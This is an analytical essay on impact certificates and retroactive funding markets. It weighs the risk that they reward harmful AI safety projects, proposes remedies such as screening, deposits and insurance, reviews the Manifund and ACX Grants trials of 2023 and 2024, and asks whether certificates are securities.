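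Ofer adds that the projects a market brings about are ones no grantmaker would fund, so they are more likely than usual to be harmful. Dawn Drescher, whose team was building a market at the time, expected investors to find good projects that grantmakers would never have heard of. Both are plausible, so a lot depends on what share of the added projects are harmful, which neither side estimated. If each good project does $100,000 of good after costs and each bad one does $1 million of harm, the market does more good than harm only if fewer than one in eleven is bad.

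The evidence for the curse itself is thin. One reader asked for a real case and complained that such reasoning had mostly stifled new ideas. Ofer offered another hypothetical example: if Covid-19 leaked from a laboratory doing research to prevent pandemics, many other scientists may have considered similar experiments and decided against them.

### Why AI safety is exposed

The AI Risk Mitigation Fund, which makes AI safety grants, contrasts its work with venture capital in *Our grantmaking process*. A startup investor can usually lose no more than the investment, but "bad grants can end up being actively harmful", so the fund tries to screen out dangerous projects.

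AI safety research can speed up AI development as well as make it safer. A technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product. Publishing a new way around a model's safeguards helps the developer fix them, but others may use it before that happens. Advocacy can also backfire. A reader of the post recalled pitching effective altruism to a billionaire in 2015 and suspected that this had made the billionaire harder to persuade later.

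Austin Chen objected that startup investors can't lose more than their stake either, and that the final buyers in an impact market at least want to do good. The best reply in the discussion was that a startup usually grows if its product is good and shuts down if its product is bad, and the people it harms can sue. A dangerous finding, however, remains public even if the team that published it closes. Another reader pointed out that anyone who wants to advance AI can already start a company. Ofer answered that it can be impossible to profit from simply publishing an important insight about how to build more powerful AI, and that an impact market could change this.

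Ofer also thinks that usually nobody can reliably tell whether a project meant to prevent a catastrophe has made one more or less likely. If so, grantmakers must already be funding some harmful projects. But investors in an impact market, unlike grantmakers, can earn more by ignoring the danger.

### How the organisers responded

Drescher's team replied that it had spent June 2021 to March 2022 thinking almost entirely about the risks. It also argued that anyone with money and a large Twitter following could already offer rewards for anything, even instructions for growing viruses. Drescher compared the market to a bazaar whose owner worries about stolen goods, and argued that if the owner adds enough security, thieves will sell elsewhere and the bazaar won't increase theft.

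Ofer answered that there was no large-scale retroactive funding for work on these risks, so a new market could tempt people who would otherwise have had nowhere to sell. This seems right, because Drescher's comparison works only if people with harmful projects already have somewhere just as good to raise money.

The team offered safeguards. It ran the market on its own server, could delete any certificate, and cancelled its next monthly contest. Drescher intended to stick to articles, papers and other texts, and the team was willing to exclude work on impact markets from future rounds.

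The last of these offers addressed another of Ofer and Cotton-Barratt's concerns. People who set up an impact market face the same one-sided bet as its investors, since they might sell the credit for setting it up if the market succeeds but won't have to pay if it does harm. The post therefore called for funders to pay for such work only in advance.

In *Apply For An ACX Grant (2024)*, Alexander wrote that AI safety and effective altruism community-building were especially dangerous areas for impact markets and that earlier rounds had avoided them. For the 2024 round, the organisers would screen projects before listing them and remove any that risked severe harm. They would also encourage the retroactive funders not to pay for projects that, given what people knew beforehand, could have caused harm.

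Alexander was reluctant to make AI safety grants himself, partly because he found the projects hard to judge, so he expected more of them to end up on the market. Someone else then had to judge whether they were dangerous, and the announcement didn't explain how. The screening didn't exclude the whole field, since *Retro funder profile and Manifund team recs ACX Grants 2024* lists AI alignment among the fields open to investors.

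### Testing the remedies

The table applies five remedies to the training method, which costs $200,000 and has an expected value of minus $1 million.

| Remedy | Effect on the example | Main cost | Who judges the danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening | The team can't sell shares if the platform spots the danger | Reviewing every proposal and losing some good ones | The platform, before the work |
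| Paying only for projects that looked beneficial beforehand | The expected payout falls from $500,000 to zero if every funder follows the rule | Working out afterwards what people should have expected | The funder, after the work |
| Letting investors only give their profits away | The expected payout is still $500,000, but altruistic investors may refuse | Fewer investors | Investors, before the work |
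| Taking a deposit that investors lose if the project does harm | A deposit above $600,000 makes the project unprofitable | Tying up money for years | Investors before the work, the funder after it |
| Requiring insurance against all harm | The premium is at least $1.5 million, so the project can't go ahead | Making good projects more expensive | Insurers before the work, a panel after it |

#### Screening

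Suppose a platform receives 100 proposals. Ten are like the training method, and the other 90 would each do $100,000 of good after costs. If investors funded all 100, the projects would do $1 million of harm overall. If a screener rejected eight of the bad projects and nine of the good ones, the rest would do $6.1 million of good overall.

To do this, the screener has to read all 100 proposals, which is the kind of work an impact market is supposed to save funders. Alexander acknowledges the problem but thinks it is somewhat easier to tell whether a project might have bad effects than whether it will work. That is probably true of a malaria drug but less clear for AI safety, where people still disagree about whether whole organisations have done more good than harm.

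One reader suggested linking each certificate to a public discussion where anyone could post a warning. Ofer replied that people in the field avoid criticising one another's work in public, and that a warning can draw attention to the finding that makes a project dangerous.

Teams and investors could also move to a platform with looser rules. However, their certificates would be worth little there unless funders followed them, and AI safety has few large funders.

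#### Attributed impact

Drescher's main remedy was attributed impact, a rule for retroactive funders. In its simplest form, people must see a project as "morally good, positive-sum, and non-risky before the action takes place". As Ofer and Cotton-Barratt describe the rule, a funder uses either the value that people could have expected beforehand or the value of the actual result, whichever is lower. The training method's expected value was minus $1 million, so the funder pays nothing even if the method turns out well.

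Taken literally, this rule would also stop investors from backing good projects that will probably fail. The $100,000 interpretability tool from earlier sections has a 20% chance of doing $1 million of good, so its expected value beforehand is $200,000. If the funder paid no more than that for a success, investors would get back at most $40,000 on average. The rule works better as a test that a project either passes or fails. The tool looked beneficial beforehand, so the funder can pay the full $1 million if it succeeds.

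In Alexander's 2024 round, funders were supposed to base the price of a success on the grant they would have made beforehand. A funder that would have refused to give the training method any grant would therefore pay nothing for it, even if it succeeded.

But a funder might also have refused a project because it didn't expect success. A commenter on the round described a project that costs $10 and that the funder gives only a 1% chance of doing $100 of good. An investor thinks the chances are much better, funds the project and turns out to be right. Investors like this are the reason to have a market, so the funder should pay when it was wrong about a project's chances, but not when it refused for fear of harm and the project turned out well by luck.

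Ofer and Cotton-Barratt doubt that funders would apply such a rule reliably. Some would buy whatever they liked. If ten future funders each had an independent 10% chance of paying $1 million for the training method after a success, its expected payout would be about $326,000, and investors could still finance it. A market with several buyers makes investors in good projects less dependent on one funder's taste, but it also gives investors in bad projects more chances to be paid.

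Hindsight makes this worse. A funder that has just watched the training method succeed may struggle to remember why anyone put the chance of harm at 50%, and the method looks beneficial to anyone who puts it below 25%. The post argues that funders can't be relied on to take possible harm into account, whereas Alexander summarises it as concluding that they should.

A team might also begin with safe work and add something dangerous later. If its project is failing, its shares are about to become worthless, so it has little to lose from a gamble. Drescher replied that the certificate wouldn't cover the new work. Ofer pointed out that a vaguely worded certificate might, especially one for a new organisation. Drescher agreed that organisations were a bad fit for impact markets. Manifund's 2026 proposal to sell shares in everything a nonprofit does would therefore need some other safeguard.

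#### Investors who can only give profits away

Alexander's 2024 round limited investors to charity dollars. Someone who bought all the shares in the training method for $200,000 could expect to end up with $500,000 to give away. The extra $300,000 would make up for $1 million of expected harm only if each dollar they gave away did more than $3.30 worth of good, so a careful altruist would usually refuse to buy the shares.

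This remedy doesn't require a central judge, but it does little about honest mistakes. Someone who buys 1% of the shares may also assume the project would go ahead without their money. And founders who keep shares still earn more if the gamble succeeds.

#### Making investors pay for harm

Some participants in the debate hoped that short sellers could push down the price of shares in harmful projects. A short seller borrows shares and sells them, hoping to buy them back later for less. Ofer explained that this wouldn't work because the shares in the training method are worth $500,000 on average, so anyone who bet on a much lower price would expect to lose money, however harmful the project was.

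A reader proposed taking a deposit instead, which the funder would destroy if it decided the project had done more harm than good. In the example, the founders and investors together spend $200,000 and expect to receive $500,000. A $600,000 deposit, which they would lose half the time, would cancel their expected profit of $300,000.

Projects with a small chance of disaster would require far larger deposits. Suppose another $200,000 project has a 99% chance of doing $1 million of good and a 1% chance of doing $1 billion of harm. Its expected value is about minus $9 million, but it would still be profitable unless the deposit were at least $79 million.

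Deposits would also burden good projects. If investors could earn 10% a year elsewhere, leaving $600,000 in an account without interest for two years would cost them $126,000, more than the interpretability tool's budget. The reader suggested starting with small deposits and raising them until there were few enough harmful projects. That might work where harm shows quickly, but trial and error is a poor way to learn about catastrophes.

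With insurance, investors would not have to put up the full amount. Each team would buy a policy covering any harm its project did, and a panel that everyone trusted would estimate the harm afterwards. The insurers would judge the risk beforehand, so the panel would need to study only the projects that seemed to have gone wrong. Covering the training method would cost at least 50% of $3 million, or $1.5 million, which is three times the method's expected payout.

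A safer project could still afford insurance. If the interpretability tool had a 1% chance of doing $3 million of harm, the policy would add at least $30,000 to its cost. Investors who wanted a 25% return would then need 81% of the shares instead of 62.5%.

Another commenter pointed out that teams would have to buy insurance before they started, when few people are thinking about selling certificates. Otherwise they could wait for a success and then insure it for almost nothing. Teams would also choose the insurer with the lowest estimate of the danger. No insurer could pay for a catastrophe that exceeded its assets, and many AI safety funders fear that kind of catastrophe most.

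None of these remedies is enough alone. Screening combined with a pass-or-fail test by the funder seems the most practical choice for a small market. It brings back some of the judgment the market was meant to replace, but the screener only has to look for danger and can leave investors to predict which remaining projects will succeed.

### Do grants and prizes have the same flaw?

A grantmaker that agreed with the figures would turn down the training method. If an optimistic funder made the grant, the team would receive the same $200,000 whatever happened. But success might help the team win larger grants later, while serious harm might lose it only its reputation and future funding, so grants also reward dangerous gambles, though less directly.

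A prize can force its sponsor to reward a harmful project. Suppose a sponsor promises $1 million for a training method that passes a particular safety test. If a method passes but also helps companies build dangerous models, the sponsor still has to pay unless the rules cover that kind of harm. In an impact market, a retroactive funder could refuse to buy the project's certificate.

A prize with a narrow target limits what people try. The sponsor can think carefully about the dangers of one target before announcing it, instead of checking hundreds of different projects. It can also set conditions, such as requiring anyone who breaks a model's safeguards to tell the model's developer privately. Some targets, such as a device that verifies how data centres use their chips, seem less likely to cause harm than an open invitation to make AI safer.

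Drescher's team regarded an impact market as a kind of prize contest and noted that long-running contests don't seem to cause catastrophes routinely. But many of those contests had narrow targets, and few entrants had investors. A team that wanted to win a prize with the training method would have to find the $200,000 itself, whereas in an impact market, investors would provide the money.

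## What the trials found

The trials of impact certificates so far are too small to settle the argument about harm. Investors put about $83,000 into the two largest trials, mostly into projects that had little potential for harm. The trials provide some evidence on whether investors choose good projects and whether funders pay for them afterwards.

In the first trial, the Impact Purchase of 2015, Paul Christiano and Katja Grace bought certificates for finished work from the people who had done it. No investors had paid for the work beforehand, so the purchases were much like small prizes. In 2022 Dawn Drescher's team ran a contest with retroactive prizes for writing on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists. Manifund's review of its first year lists only "a few small experiments with retroactive funding" before it and no notable marketplace. Manifund has an interest in being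 seen as the first, but the description seems fair.

### The 2023 forecasting round

In early 2023 Scott Alexander promised to spend $20,000 to $40,000 on forecasting projects that turned out well. Manifund ran the auctions, which were open only to accredited investors. Alexander's *Impact Market Mini Grants Update* told investors to expect payment in six months.

Eighteen projects found investors, who paid a total of $33,220 for shares. At those prices, all the shares in these projects, including the ones founders kept, were worth about $45,000. This was more than Alexander had said he would spend, so shareholders as a group were bound to lose money.

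Five judges, including Alexander and Manifund's founder, Austin Chen, then valued each project, and Alexander offered to buy all its shares at the median valuation. The medians totaled $21,125, and only one project was valued at more than its investors had paid. Alexander and Chen thought some of the losing projects were great, so they raised their offers for two of them by a combined $10,000. That brought the total to $31,125 and the number of profitable projects to three.

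| Project | Valuation when investors bought | Final offer for all the shares | Investors got back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Course on rationality and effective altruism at the University of Maryland | $300 | $7,500 | 25 times their money |
| OPTIC, a forecasting tournament for students | About $5,000 | $9,200 | 1.8 times |
| Manifolio, a tool that works out how much to bet on the prediction site Manifold | About $5,300 | $9,200 | 1.7 times |
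| Study of how well people forecast long-run effects | About $3,000 | $2,000 | Two thirds |

The other fourteen projects shared about $3,200. Founders had kept some of the shares, so investors got back at most $26,800 of their $33,220. If Alexander had stuck to the medians, investors would have got back at most about $19,300.

#### The 25-fold return

Max Morawski, who taught at the University of Maryland, expected about ten students for his course and got 60. One investor, Benjamin Cosman, had bought all the shares in the project for $300 and made a profit of $7,200. Morawski had no shares left, so he earned nothing from the course's success, though Alexander offered to cover some of his other expenses.

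The course was hard to value. Alexander tried assuming that Morawski would teach it for three years and that 5% of his students, or nine people, would become committed effective altruists. If half of them would have found the movement anyway, that leaves about four, of whom perhaps two would each do $100,000 worth of good. That would make the course worth about $200,000, although Alexander put it at $100,000. He distrusted the result because the same reasoning would make recruiting people look better than almost any other use of money. Most of the judges settled on between $5,000 and $10,000.

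A reader complained that it was close to parody for a panel of rationalists to value the teaching of rationalism so highly without waiting to see what the students did with it. Alexander replied that 60 students was far more than he would have expected from the proposal. That justifies rewarding the unexpectedly high number of students, but the judges were still estimating most of the course's value in advance. The course also had little to do with forecasting, the subject of the round.

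#### The $8,000 project

The project that raised the most money, $8,000, subsidised markets on Polymarket, a site where people bet real money on future events. The founder did what the proposal had promised, but the judges couldn't see why these markets were better than the many others already on the site. Alexander counted this against the investors, whose job was to predict what he and the other judges would want.

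Chen later pointed out that a member of the founder's family had invested $7,400 of the $8,000. He thought this was closer to a founder keeping shares than to an outsider deciding the project was good. Excluding that money, investors spent about $26,000 across the whole round. Chen considered this reasonable for work worth $21,000 to $31,000, though some of that value belonged to founders.

#### A good project that nobody bought

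The Base Rate Times is a site that presents prediction markets in the style of a newspaper. Its founder, Marcel, valued it at $20,000 but found no investors willing to pay that price. He built it with his own money, and the judges later valued it at $6,000. Only Morawski's course received a higher median valuation from the judges.

The investors were right to refuse, since they would have lost most of their money at $20,000. Marcel had set the price too high, whereas Morawski had set it too low. Alexander noted that under an ordinary grant, Marcel would have asked for what the site cost to build and probably received it. A founder who sells shares also has to guess what the finished work will be worth, and most founders have no experience of that.

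One reader suggested that every founder sell 75% of the shares, with the auction setting only the price. This would be closer to venture capital, where founders usually sell a standard fraction of the company in each round. An organiser liked the idea of a default split but replied that the auction had already worked in much the same way. Founders had set their minimum valuations in advance, and the founder of the Base Rate Times had set his very high.

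#### From $1,000 to $50,000

The judges disagreed most about Devansh Mehta's project, an impact market for investigative journalism in India. Marcus Abramovitch, then Manifold's top-ranked forecaster, valued it at $50,000, more than twice what the other judges gave all eighteen projects combined. Alexander used the median valuation, which was $1,000. If he had used the average, he would have had to offer at least $10,000.

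Abramovitch explained that he saw a 5% to 10% chance that the project would be worth more than $1 million. Chen had called the $50,000 crazy for some design mock-ups and code, but he found a 5% chance of $1 million, which has the same expected value, "kinda reasonable". He still objected that the judges were supposed to pay for results.

Alexander felt the round had failed Mehta. Retroactive funders are meant to avoid predicting the future, but Mehta hadn't finished his project, so the judges had to predict how it would turn out. Alexander therefore let Mehta and his main investor choose between taking the $1,000 immediately and waiting until the project ended, when they would receive whatever Alexander thought it was worth, from nothing up to $10,000.

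#### A judge's doubts

In *Austin's Scores*, his notes on judging the round, Chen writes that someone could have persuaded him to double or halve any of his valuations, though he was more confident of his ranking. He had expected to compare different kinds of impact, such as a widely read blog post and a software tool, but often the main question was whether the founder had delivered anything at all. He also noticed that a project's cost influenced his valuations more than its achievements did.

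Chen attributed almost all the value of the projects he judged to OPTIC, Manifolio and the Base Rate Times. He did not include the course that made 25 times its investor's money. At first he had thought Manifolio too geeky and the Base Rate Times possibly a scam, and he was pleased to be wrong. He doubted that investors, himself included, had picked winners well, and suspected that Alexander had chosen better projects in his earlier round of ordinary grants. However, that round offered much more money, which may have attracted more serious applicants.

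Chen also invested in Manifolio, judged it and was one of its final buyers. The tool was useful to Manifold, which he partly owned. Alexander allowed this because the round was a test and Chen was still mostly giving money away. In a larger market, other investors would have good reason to object.

### What eighteen projects can show

Alexander compared the three profitable projects, about one in six, with the roughly 35% of venture capital investments that make money. The gap could be bad luck, since three or fewer projects would succeed about 8% of the time if each had a 35% chance of making money. Under the original rule, though, only one project succeeded, and a result that low would happen only about one time in 200 at the same odds.

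Neither figure is a good measure of investors' judgment, because returns also depended on the prices they paid and on how much the only buyer had to spend. Alexander himself said the market was fake in many ways. Every investor had to sell to the same person on the same date, and that person's budget stayed the same however well the projects did.

The trial provides little evidence that investors chose well or badly once two unusual projects are excluded from the sample of eighteen. Investors put the most money, $8,000, into a project the judges didn't want, but most of it came from one family. They valued the eventual winner at only $300, but it was a course that its own teacher expected to be small. Nobody ran a comparable set of grants alongside the market.

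The sums also limited what founders could do. One raised $540 for a research project and six months later had released none of the code, data or papers he had promised. He blamed himself, but admitted that he had greatly overestimated how much of his time $540 could buy.

Still, the round showed that the process could work from start to finish. Founders sold shares to strangers, judges valued the results, and Alexander paid more than he had promised. He rated the trial four out of ten.

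### The 2024 market

For his next round, Alexander tried to fix the problem of having only one buyer. ACX Grants made 33 direct grants totaling $1.35 million. Applicants who didn't get one could sell certificates on Manifund, which listed more than 50 proposals. Investors could use charity dollars, so they no longer had to be accredited. This also solved a problem a reader had raised after the first round, that people in high tax brackets could deduct a donation but not the purchase of a certificate.

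Manifund named five possible buyers, which together gave away roughly $5 million to $33 million a year. Two were the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Alexander's next grant round. The other three were the Long-Term Future Fund and its sister funds for animal welfare and for building up the effective altruism movement. All three belonged to one organisation, EA Funds, so the five buyers were not all independent of one another. In its *ACX Grants 2 Pitch to Retro Funders*, Manifold had particularly sought buyers from outside effective altruism, such as funders of biology research, but none of the five came from outside it.

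Several of the proposals concerned AI. One researcher wanted to run a public Turing test, in which people try to tell whether they are talking to a person or a machine. Other applicants proposed videos about AI risk and a study of the economic disruption that very capable AI might cause. Manifold's *Which ACX Grants 2024 impact certs will meet their minimum funding* lists a certificate for the first year of AI Safety Tokyo among those that raised enough money.

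#### What investors put in

Manifund reported in 2024 that investors had funded 12 projects with about $50,000, at a combined valuation of about $200,000. The average project therefore raised a little over $4,000 for a quarter of its shares. The market raised less than 4% of what ACX Grants gave directly.

Some of this money came from investors Manifund had recruited. Halfway through, when few investors had turned up, Manifund offered people $500 each to put into certificates. It received 26 applications within days and accepted 24. One donor, Anton Makiievskyi, funded all 24 and gave an extra $5,000 to a participant whose comments had impressed him. The group helped allocate about $17,000, or about a third of what the market raised.

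Manifund considered this part of the trial a great success. The participants wrote thoughtful comments, and the 17 who filled in a survey rated the experience 3.8 out of 5 on average. But they were spending small amounts of someone else's money, much as Manifund's regrantors do. Some found the valuations and auctions extremely confusing, and some strongly disliked being asked to seek a profit.

Manifund suggested several reasons for the lack of interest. Alexander had already funded the most obviously good projects. The rest ranged from chicken welfare law to a car that chips wood, so investors struggled to compare them. The funders' broad goals also made it hard to guess what they would pay for.

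#### How the funders were supposed to pay

Alexander illustrated the rule for pricing a success with a conference that had a 50% chance of going well. If the Long-Term Future Fund would have given the conference $20,000 beforehand, it would pay $40,000 for the certificate after the conference succeeded.

Readers of the announcement struggled to work out what this meant in other cases. One critic changed his mind several times during the discussion, partly because an example on Manifund's site seemed to use a different rule. At one point he concluded that "there is no mechanism and funders will do whatever they feel like". Another commenter warned that if a market with unsound rules failed, people would learn little from it, because they couldn't tell whether the rules or the whole idea was at fault.

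The funders' commitment was weak too. Manifund's *ACX Grants 2024* (2024) says only that they had "expressed interest in giving prizes". *Invest in ACX Grants projects!*, a March 2024 invitation to investors, promised that the funders would review the projects after a year.

#### What the funders paid

There appears to be no public record that any of the five funders has paid for a 2024 certificate.

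Alexander had said that he would judge the certificates by the same standards as new applications, but in *Open Questions For Future ACX Grants Rounds* (2025) he called this "meaningless/underspecified", because the projects would have a track record and new applications don't. He considered asking his evaluators what the results were worth. He also considered presenting each project to them as a new charity to see how much they would give it, but couldn't think of a way to make that work.

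That autumn he announced 42 new grants in *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) and wrote that he hadn't "gotten to the impact certificates yet". No announcement of payments seems to have followed. The Long-Term Future Fund, another of the five possible buyers, is now closing.

The funders would have needed to spend only about $200,000 between them, or 4% of what they gave away in a low year, to return investors' money in full on average. They may have thought that reviewing twelve small and very different projects was a poor use of their time. Investors had already donated the money, so none of them lost anything personally, but those who had chosen well got nothing to reinvest.

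This is a small example of the commitment problem. In 2023 Alexander had promised to pay a fixed sum on a set date, and he did. The five funders in 2024 had said only that they were interested in paying for whatever they liked, and they lost little by delaying.

### Smaller experiments

Manifund tested other designs on a smaller scale, including a market in the AI Worldviews Contest, where none of the winning authors sold shares.

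#### The Manifold Community Fund

From November 2023 to February 2024, Manifund ran a market for projects that would help Manifold's users. It planned three monthly payments of about $10,000 but paid $16,000 in total to 12 projects.

The monthly payments were supposed to let investors sell early. Each month, the judges offered to buy shares at a price that reflected only the work done so far. Anyone who expected more work thought the shares were worth more than that, so nobody sold until the last month. Founders found the judges' comments useful, but the judges grew tired of evaluating. Fewer took part in each round, and the final round was a month late.

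Manifund also tried to make trading easier. In earlier rounds very few people had traded after the first sale, partly because a seller had to find someone who wanted to buy at that moment. Manifund added an automated market maker, software that always quotes a price for buying or selling, so traders no longer had to find each other. People traded more, but shares in every project ended up overpriced. Investors who thought a project was worthless couldn't bet against it unless they already owned shares to sell. The software also needed a starting stock of shares and cash, and Manifund had to inflate the opening valuations to supply them.

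A third change was to drop the auction and let founders name their own price. This was easier to understand, but the right price was harder to choose because founders could no longer set a low minimum and let bidders offer more. They had to name one sum, knowing they might get nothing if it was too high. Manifund found that people were more confused than before.

The best projects received no money from investors. They included Calibration City, a site that checks how accurate prediction markets are, and improvements to Manifold's code. Their creators did the work anyway and were paid afterwards, so Manifund concluded that a simple prize would have worked just as well.

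#### The ChinaTalk essay contest

ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast about China and technology, held a contest for essays that made bold predictions about China. The three best essays would share $6,000 in prizes, and contestants could sell shares in their possible winnings. Manifund officially partnered with the organisers, which it had not done for the AI Worldviews Contest.

The contest attracted no investors. Manifund expected 50 to 100 essays but received fewer than it hoped for, and the certificates confused the contestants. An official partnership was evidently not enough to make people want shares in essays, and with $6,000 at stake, an investor had little to gain from reading dozens of entries.

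#### AI Safety Impact Markets

Drescher's team ran AI Safety Impact Markets, later called GiveWiki, a site that rewarded successful donors with influence instead of money. This avoided the legal problems of selling certificates.

Donors listed their past donations, and the site scored each donor by how well the projects they had funded turned out. It then recommended other projects, giving more weight to the choices of donors with high scores. Someone with a good record could therefore influence where other people donated. Drescher compared the site to Yelp, except that reviewers counted for more if their earlier choices had gone well.

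To attract experienced donors, the site also asked other people to register how much of their annual giving they might direct by its recommendations. By the time of a 2023 talk, the total was $390,000, and Drescher hoped for $1 million or more. An expert who influenced a tenth of the $390,000 would have directed $39,000, a good reward for entering a few donations. But the people who registered had only expressed interest and hadn't committed to following the site's recommendations, which Drescher admitted were not yet very robust.

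The site didn't need a retroactive funder to pay anyone, but someone still had to decide which projects had succeeded. Donors entered their own records, so they could have left out their failures. Drescher planned to introduce tradable credits, modelled on carbon credits, in a later phase, so the experiment tested a way of finding good judges of projects but not whether investors would finance the work.

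### How Manifund changed its mind

In its review of 2023, Manifund gave impact certificates seven out of ten. It also gave seven to the forecasting round, which Alexander had rated four and Chen had rated six soon after the results. Manifund said certificates were working as intended but not yet meeting a clear demand. A market needs founders, investors and a retroactive funder at the same time, and Manifund thought the funder was the hardest to find, because most donors want to pay for future work. In theory, investors would also look for good projects and help them along, but few did. Manifund suspected that the sums were too small or that it hadn't found expert investors.

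By spring 2024, after the Manifold Community Fund, the ChinaTalk contest and the investment stage of the 2024 market, Manifund was less excited about impact markets, which it had been founded to promote. It had struggled to interest investors and had not yet found a case in which certificates led to better funding decisions.

Manifund had already shifted most of its effort to regranting, which a donor offered to fund while Manifund waited six months for the forecasting projects to finish. In 2023, projects received about $2 million as grants and only $45,000 through certificates. Manifund has run its AI safety regranting programme every year since.

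In 2026 Chen proposed a session on the future of impact markets at a conference whose speakers included Christiano and Alexander, but nobody signed up. He later conceded that Manifund's original plan to prove the idea with small trials hadn't worked. He argued that impact markets aren't worth the complication at a small scale, because few people have the skills of a good early investor and coordinating everyone takes a lot of work. He still considered them the best way known to coordinate philanthropy on a large scale, and thought the money coming from AI companies made this the right time to return to them. For now, Manifund is building demonstrations such as impact-exchange.org, which uses no real money.

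### The idea or its scale

Chen's explanation has some merit, though it is convenient for supporters of the idea because only a very large trial could refute it. If an expert needs ten hours, at $100 an hour, to study a project properly, the research costs $1,000. That is about a quarter of what the average project raised on the 2024 market, but only 1% of the cost of the $100,000 interpretability tool. Investors in all of these trials had little financial reason to research projects carefully.

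The trials also mostly involved projects that people could do in their spare time, where money in advance matters least. The Base Rate Times and the best community projects didn't need investors. An AI safety team that has to pay salaries and rent computers for a year does need money in advance, so a simple prize would work less well for it.

The trials' small scale explains only some of what went wrong. In a larger market, judges would still find it hard to put a dollar value on finished work, and their disagreements would matter more because more money would be at stake. Founders might get better at setting prices with practice, but only if they took part repeatedly. The missing 2024 payments are the most worrying result. The buyers, unlike those in the first round, had plenty of money compared with the size of the market, but apparently it made no difference. A larger market would give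 buyers more reason to protect their reputations, but they would also save more by not paying.

The trials are strong evidence against small rounds with vague promises, but only weak evidence against impact markets in general. They also provide no good evidence for the central claim that investors can find projects that grantmakers would miss.

The 2024 market could have tested that claim, because investors were choosing among projects that Alexander had decided not to fund. One commenter on Manifund's announcement pointed out that if Alexander's own programme later paid well for one of them, the investor would have chosen better than he did by his own standards. Twelve projects would not have settled the matter, but two or three clear successes would have been the best evidence so far that the idea works. The funders would only have had to value the twelve projects to find out.

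## What the choice means for funders and founders

None of the funders in the 2024 market appears to have paid for a certificate. This did the founders little harm because investors had already funded their projects, but entrants in a prize contest would have worked for nothing if the sponsor had failed to pay.

The table compares three offers to the team behind the $100,000 interpretability tool, which has a 20% chance of success and would earn $1 million from a funder if it succeeds. It shows what the team gains or loses after paying its costs, including its own salaries.

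| | Grant | Prize, with no investor | Certificate, with 62.5% of the shares sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money before the work | $100,000 | None | $100,000 |
| The tool works | $0 | +$900,000 | +$375,000 |
| The tool fails | $0 | –$100,000 | $0 |
| Average | $0 | +$100,000 | +$75,000 |

The prize is worth the most on average, but four times out of five the team would lose $100,000, which few researchers can afford. Selling a certificate protects the team from that loss but costs it $25,000 on average, which is the investor's expected profit. A grant pays nothing extra if the tool succeeds, but the team doesn't have to set a price, and its income doesn't depend on what judges think of the finished tool.

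A founder who can get a grant for the full cost should usually take it. Certificates make more sense for founders whom grantmakers have turned down, or who expect much better results than grantmakers do.

### Setting a price

A founder who sells certificates has to decide what share of the project to sell and at what price. Most founders in the 2023 forecasting round weren't shown this decision, because selling the whole project was the default. Astral Codex Ten told founders that they didn't need to understand certificates and warned that keeping shares might complicate their taxes. Anyone who still wanted to keep some had to find the option under "advanced settings". Given that default, it isn't surprising that one founder sold an entire project for a small fraction of its final price.

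The interpretability team could easily make the same mistake. If it sold all its shares for the $100,000 it needed, it would give up $375,000 if the project succeeded. But if it insisted on keeping half, an investor who wanted a 25% return would refuse, and the project wouldn't start. The second mistake is usually worse for a team with no other money. An auction with a low minimum is a good compromise, provided several people bid.

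Setting too high a starting price can also hurt a founder later. In the 2024 round, Alexander said he wouldn't buy certificates that he valued at less than half their starting price. If the team had started at $160,000 and he thought the result was worth $70,000, he wouldn't have bought the team's remaining shares.

Founders who keep shares and teams that enter prize contests learn the judges' opinion only after they do the work, whereas grant applicants learn it beforehand and can drop a rejected idea. Founders and contest teams also have to work to the judges' timetable. In 2023 the judges counted only what founders had finished by September 1, so founders with slower projects had a reason to rush out something they could show.

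### What changes for the funder

A retroactive funder does most of its vetting after the work is done, but it has to do some beforehand. In the 2024 round, Manifund urged funders to publish how they would value projects and how much they expected to pay, with examples of their past grants. After the work, the funders would read each project's description and the founder's updates and decide on a value. Retroactive funding saves funders time if the market screens out most proposals, but much less if nearly every proposal finds an investor.

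The funder also gives up the control it would have with a grant, where it can attach conditions, pay in stages or ask the team to change its plan. A prize sponsor chooses the target but can't easily change it once teams have started. In an impact market, founders choose the projects, and the funder can influence them only by announcing what it wants to buy. Leaving the choice to founders is useful to a funder that has run out of ideas, but risky in areas where a project could do serious harm.

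Promises tie up money as well. A funder that makes ten $100,000 grants knows from the start that they will cost $1 million. If it instead promises $1 million for each success, and ten teams each have an independent 20% chance of succeeding, its expected payout is $2 million, but it could owe $10 million. A $4 million reserve would cover the payouts about 97% of the time. The funder can invest the reserve while it waits, but it can't give that money to anyone else.

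Paying for work that would have happened anyway can cancel the savings. Suppose the funder buys five successful tools at $625,000 each, the lowest price at which investors would take part, and two of the teams would have built theirs without the promise of payment. The funder has spent $3.1 million to bring about three tools, or just over $1 million each, which is slightly more than a tool is worth to it. A grantmaker can make the same mistake, but it can at least ask applicants what they will do if it turns them down.

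Publicity is a main benefit of a prize because it attracts people the sponsor has never heard of. An impact market can help a funder that wants less attention. In 2024 Alexander turned down a proposal to give students in Bangalore copies of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a fan fiction novel that has drawn many readers into effective altruism. People had been angry the last time someone spent charitable money on printing it. He suggested that if an investor funded the project and someone later showed that it had done good, he could buy the certificate without looking crazy. But a retroactive funder that publishes its valuations has to tell some founders publicly that their work was worth nothing.

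### When a certificate is a security

In the United States, anyone who sells a security must register the sale with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) or qualify for an exemption. Securities include stocks, bonds, and "investment contracts". An investment contract is any arrangement in which a person invests money in a common enterprise and reasonably expects a profit from the efforts of others. The Supreme Court set this test in *SEC v. W. J. Howey Co.* (1946), and the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) explain it in *Application of the Federal Securities Laws to Certain Types of Crypto Assets* (2026).

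An investor who buys 62.5% of the interpretability tool seems to fit this description. The investor puts in $100,000, shares the proceeds with the founders and makes a profit only if the team does good work. Calling the shares "impact certificates" doesn't change this, because courts judge a deal by its economic reality.

Securities laws generally don't apply to things people buy to use, and a donor who buys a certificate only to keep and display it resembles a collector. But the same certificate could also go to a speculator. The SEC and CFTC treat digital collectibles as non-securities only if they carry no rights to future income, so a hypercert turned into a blockchain token would probably not qualify if it gave its owner a right to later payments.

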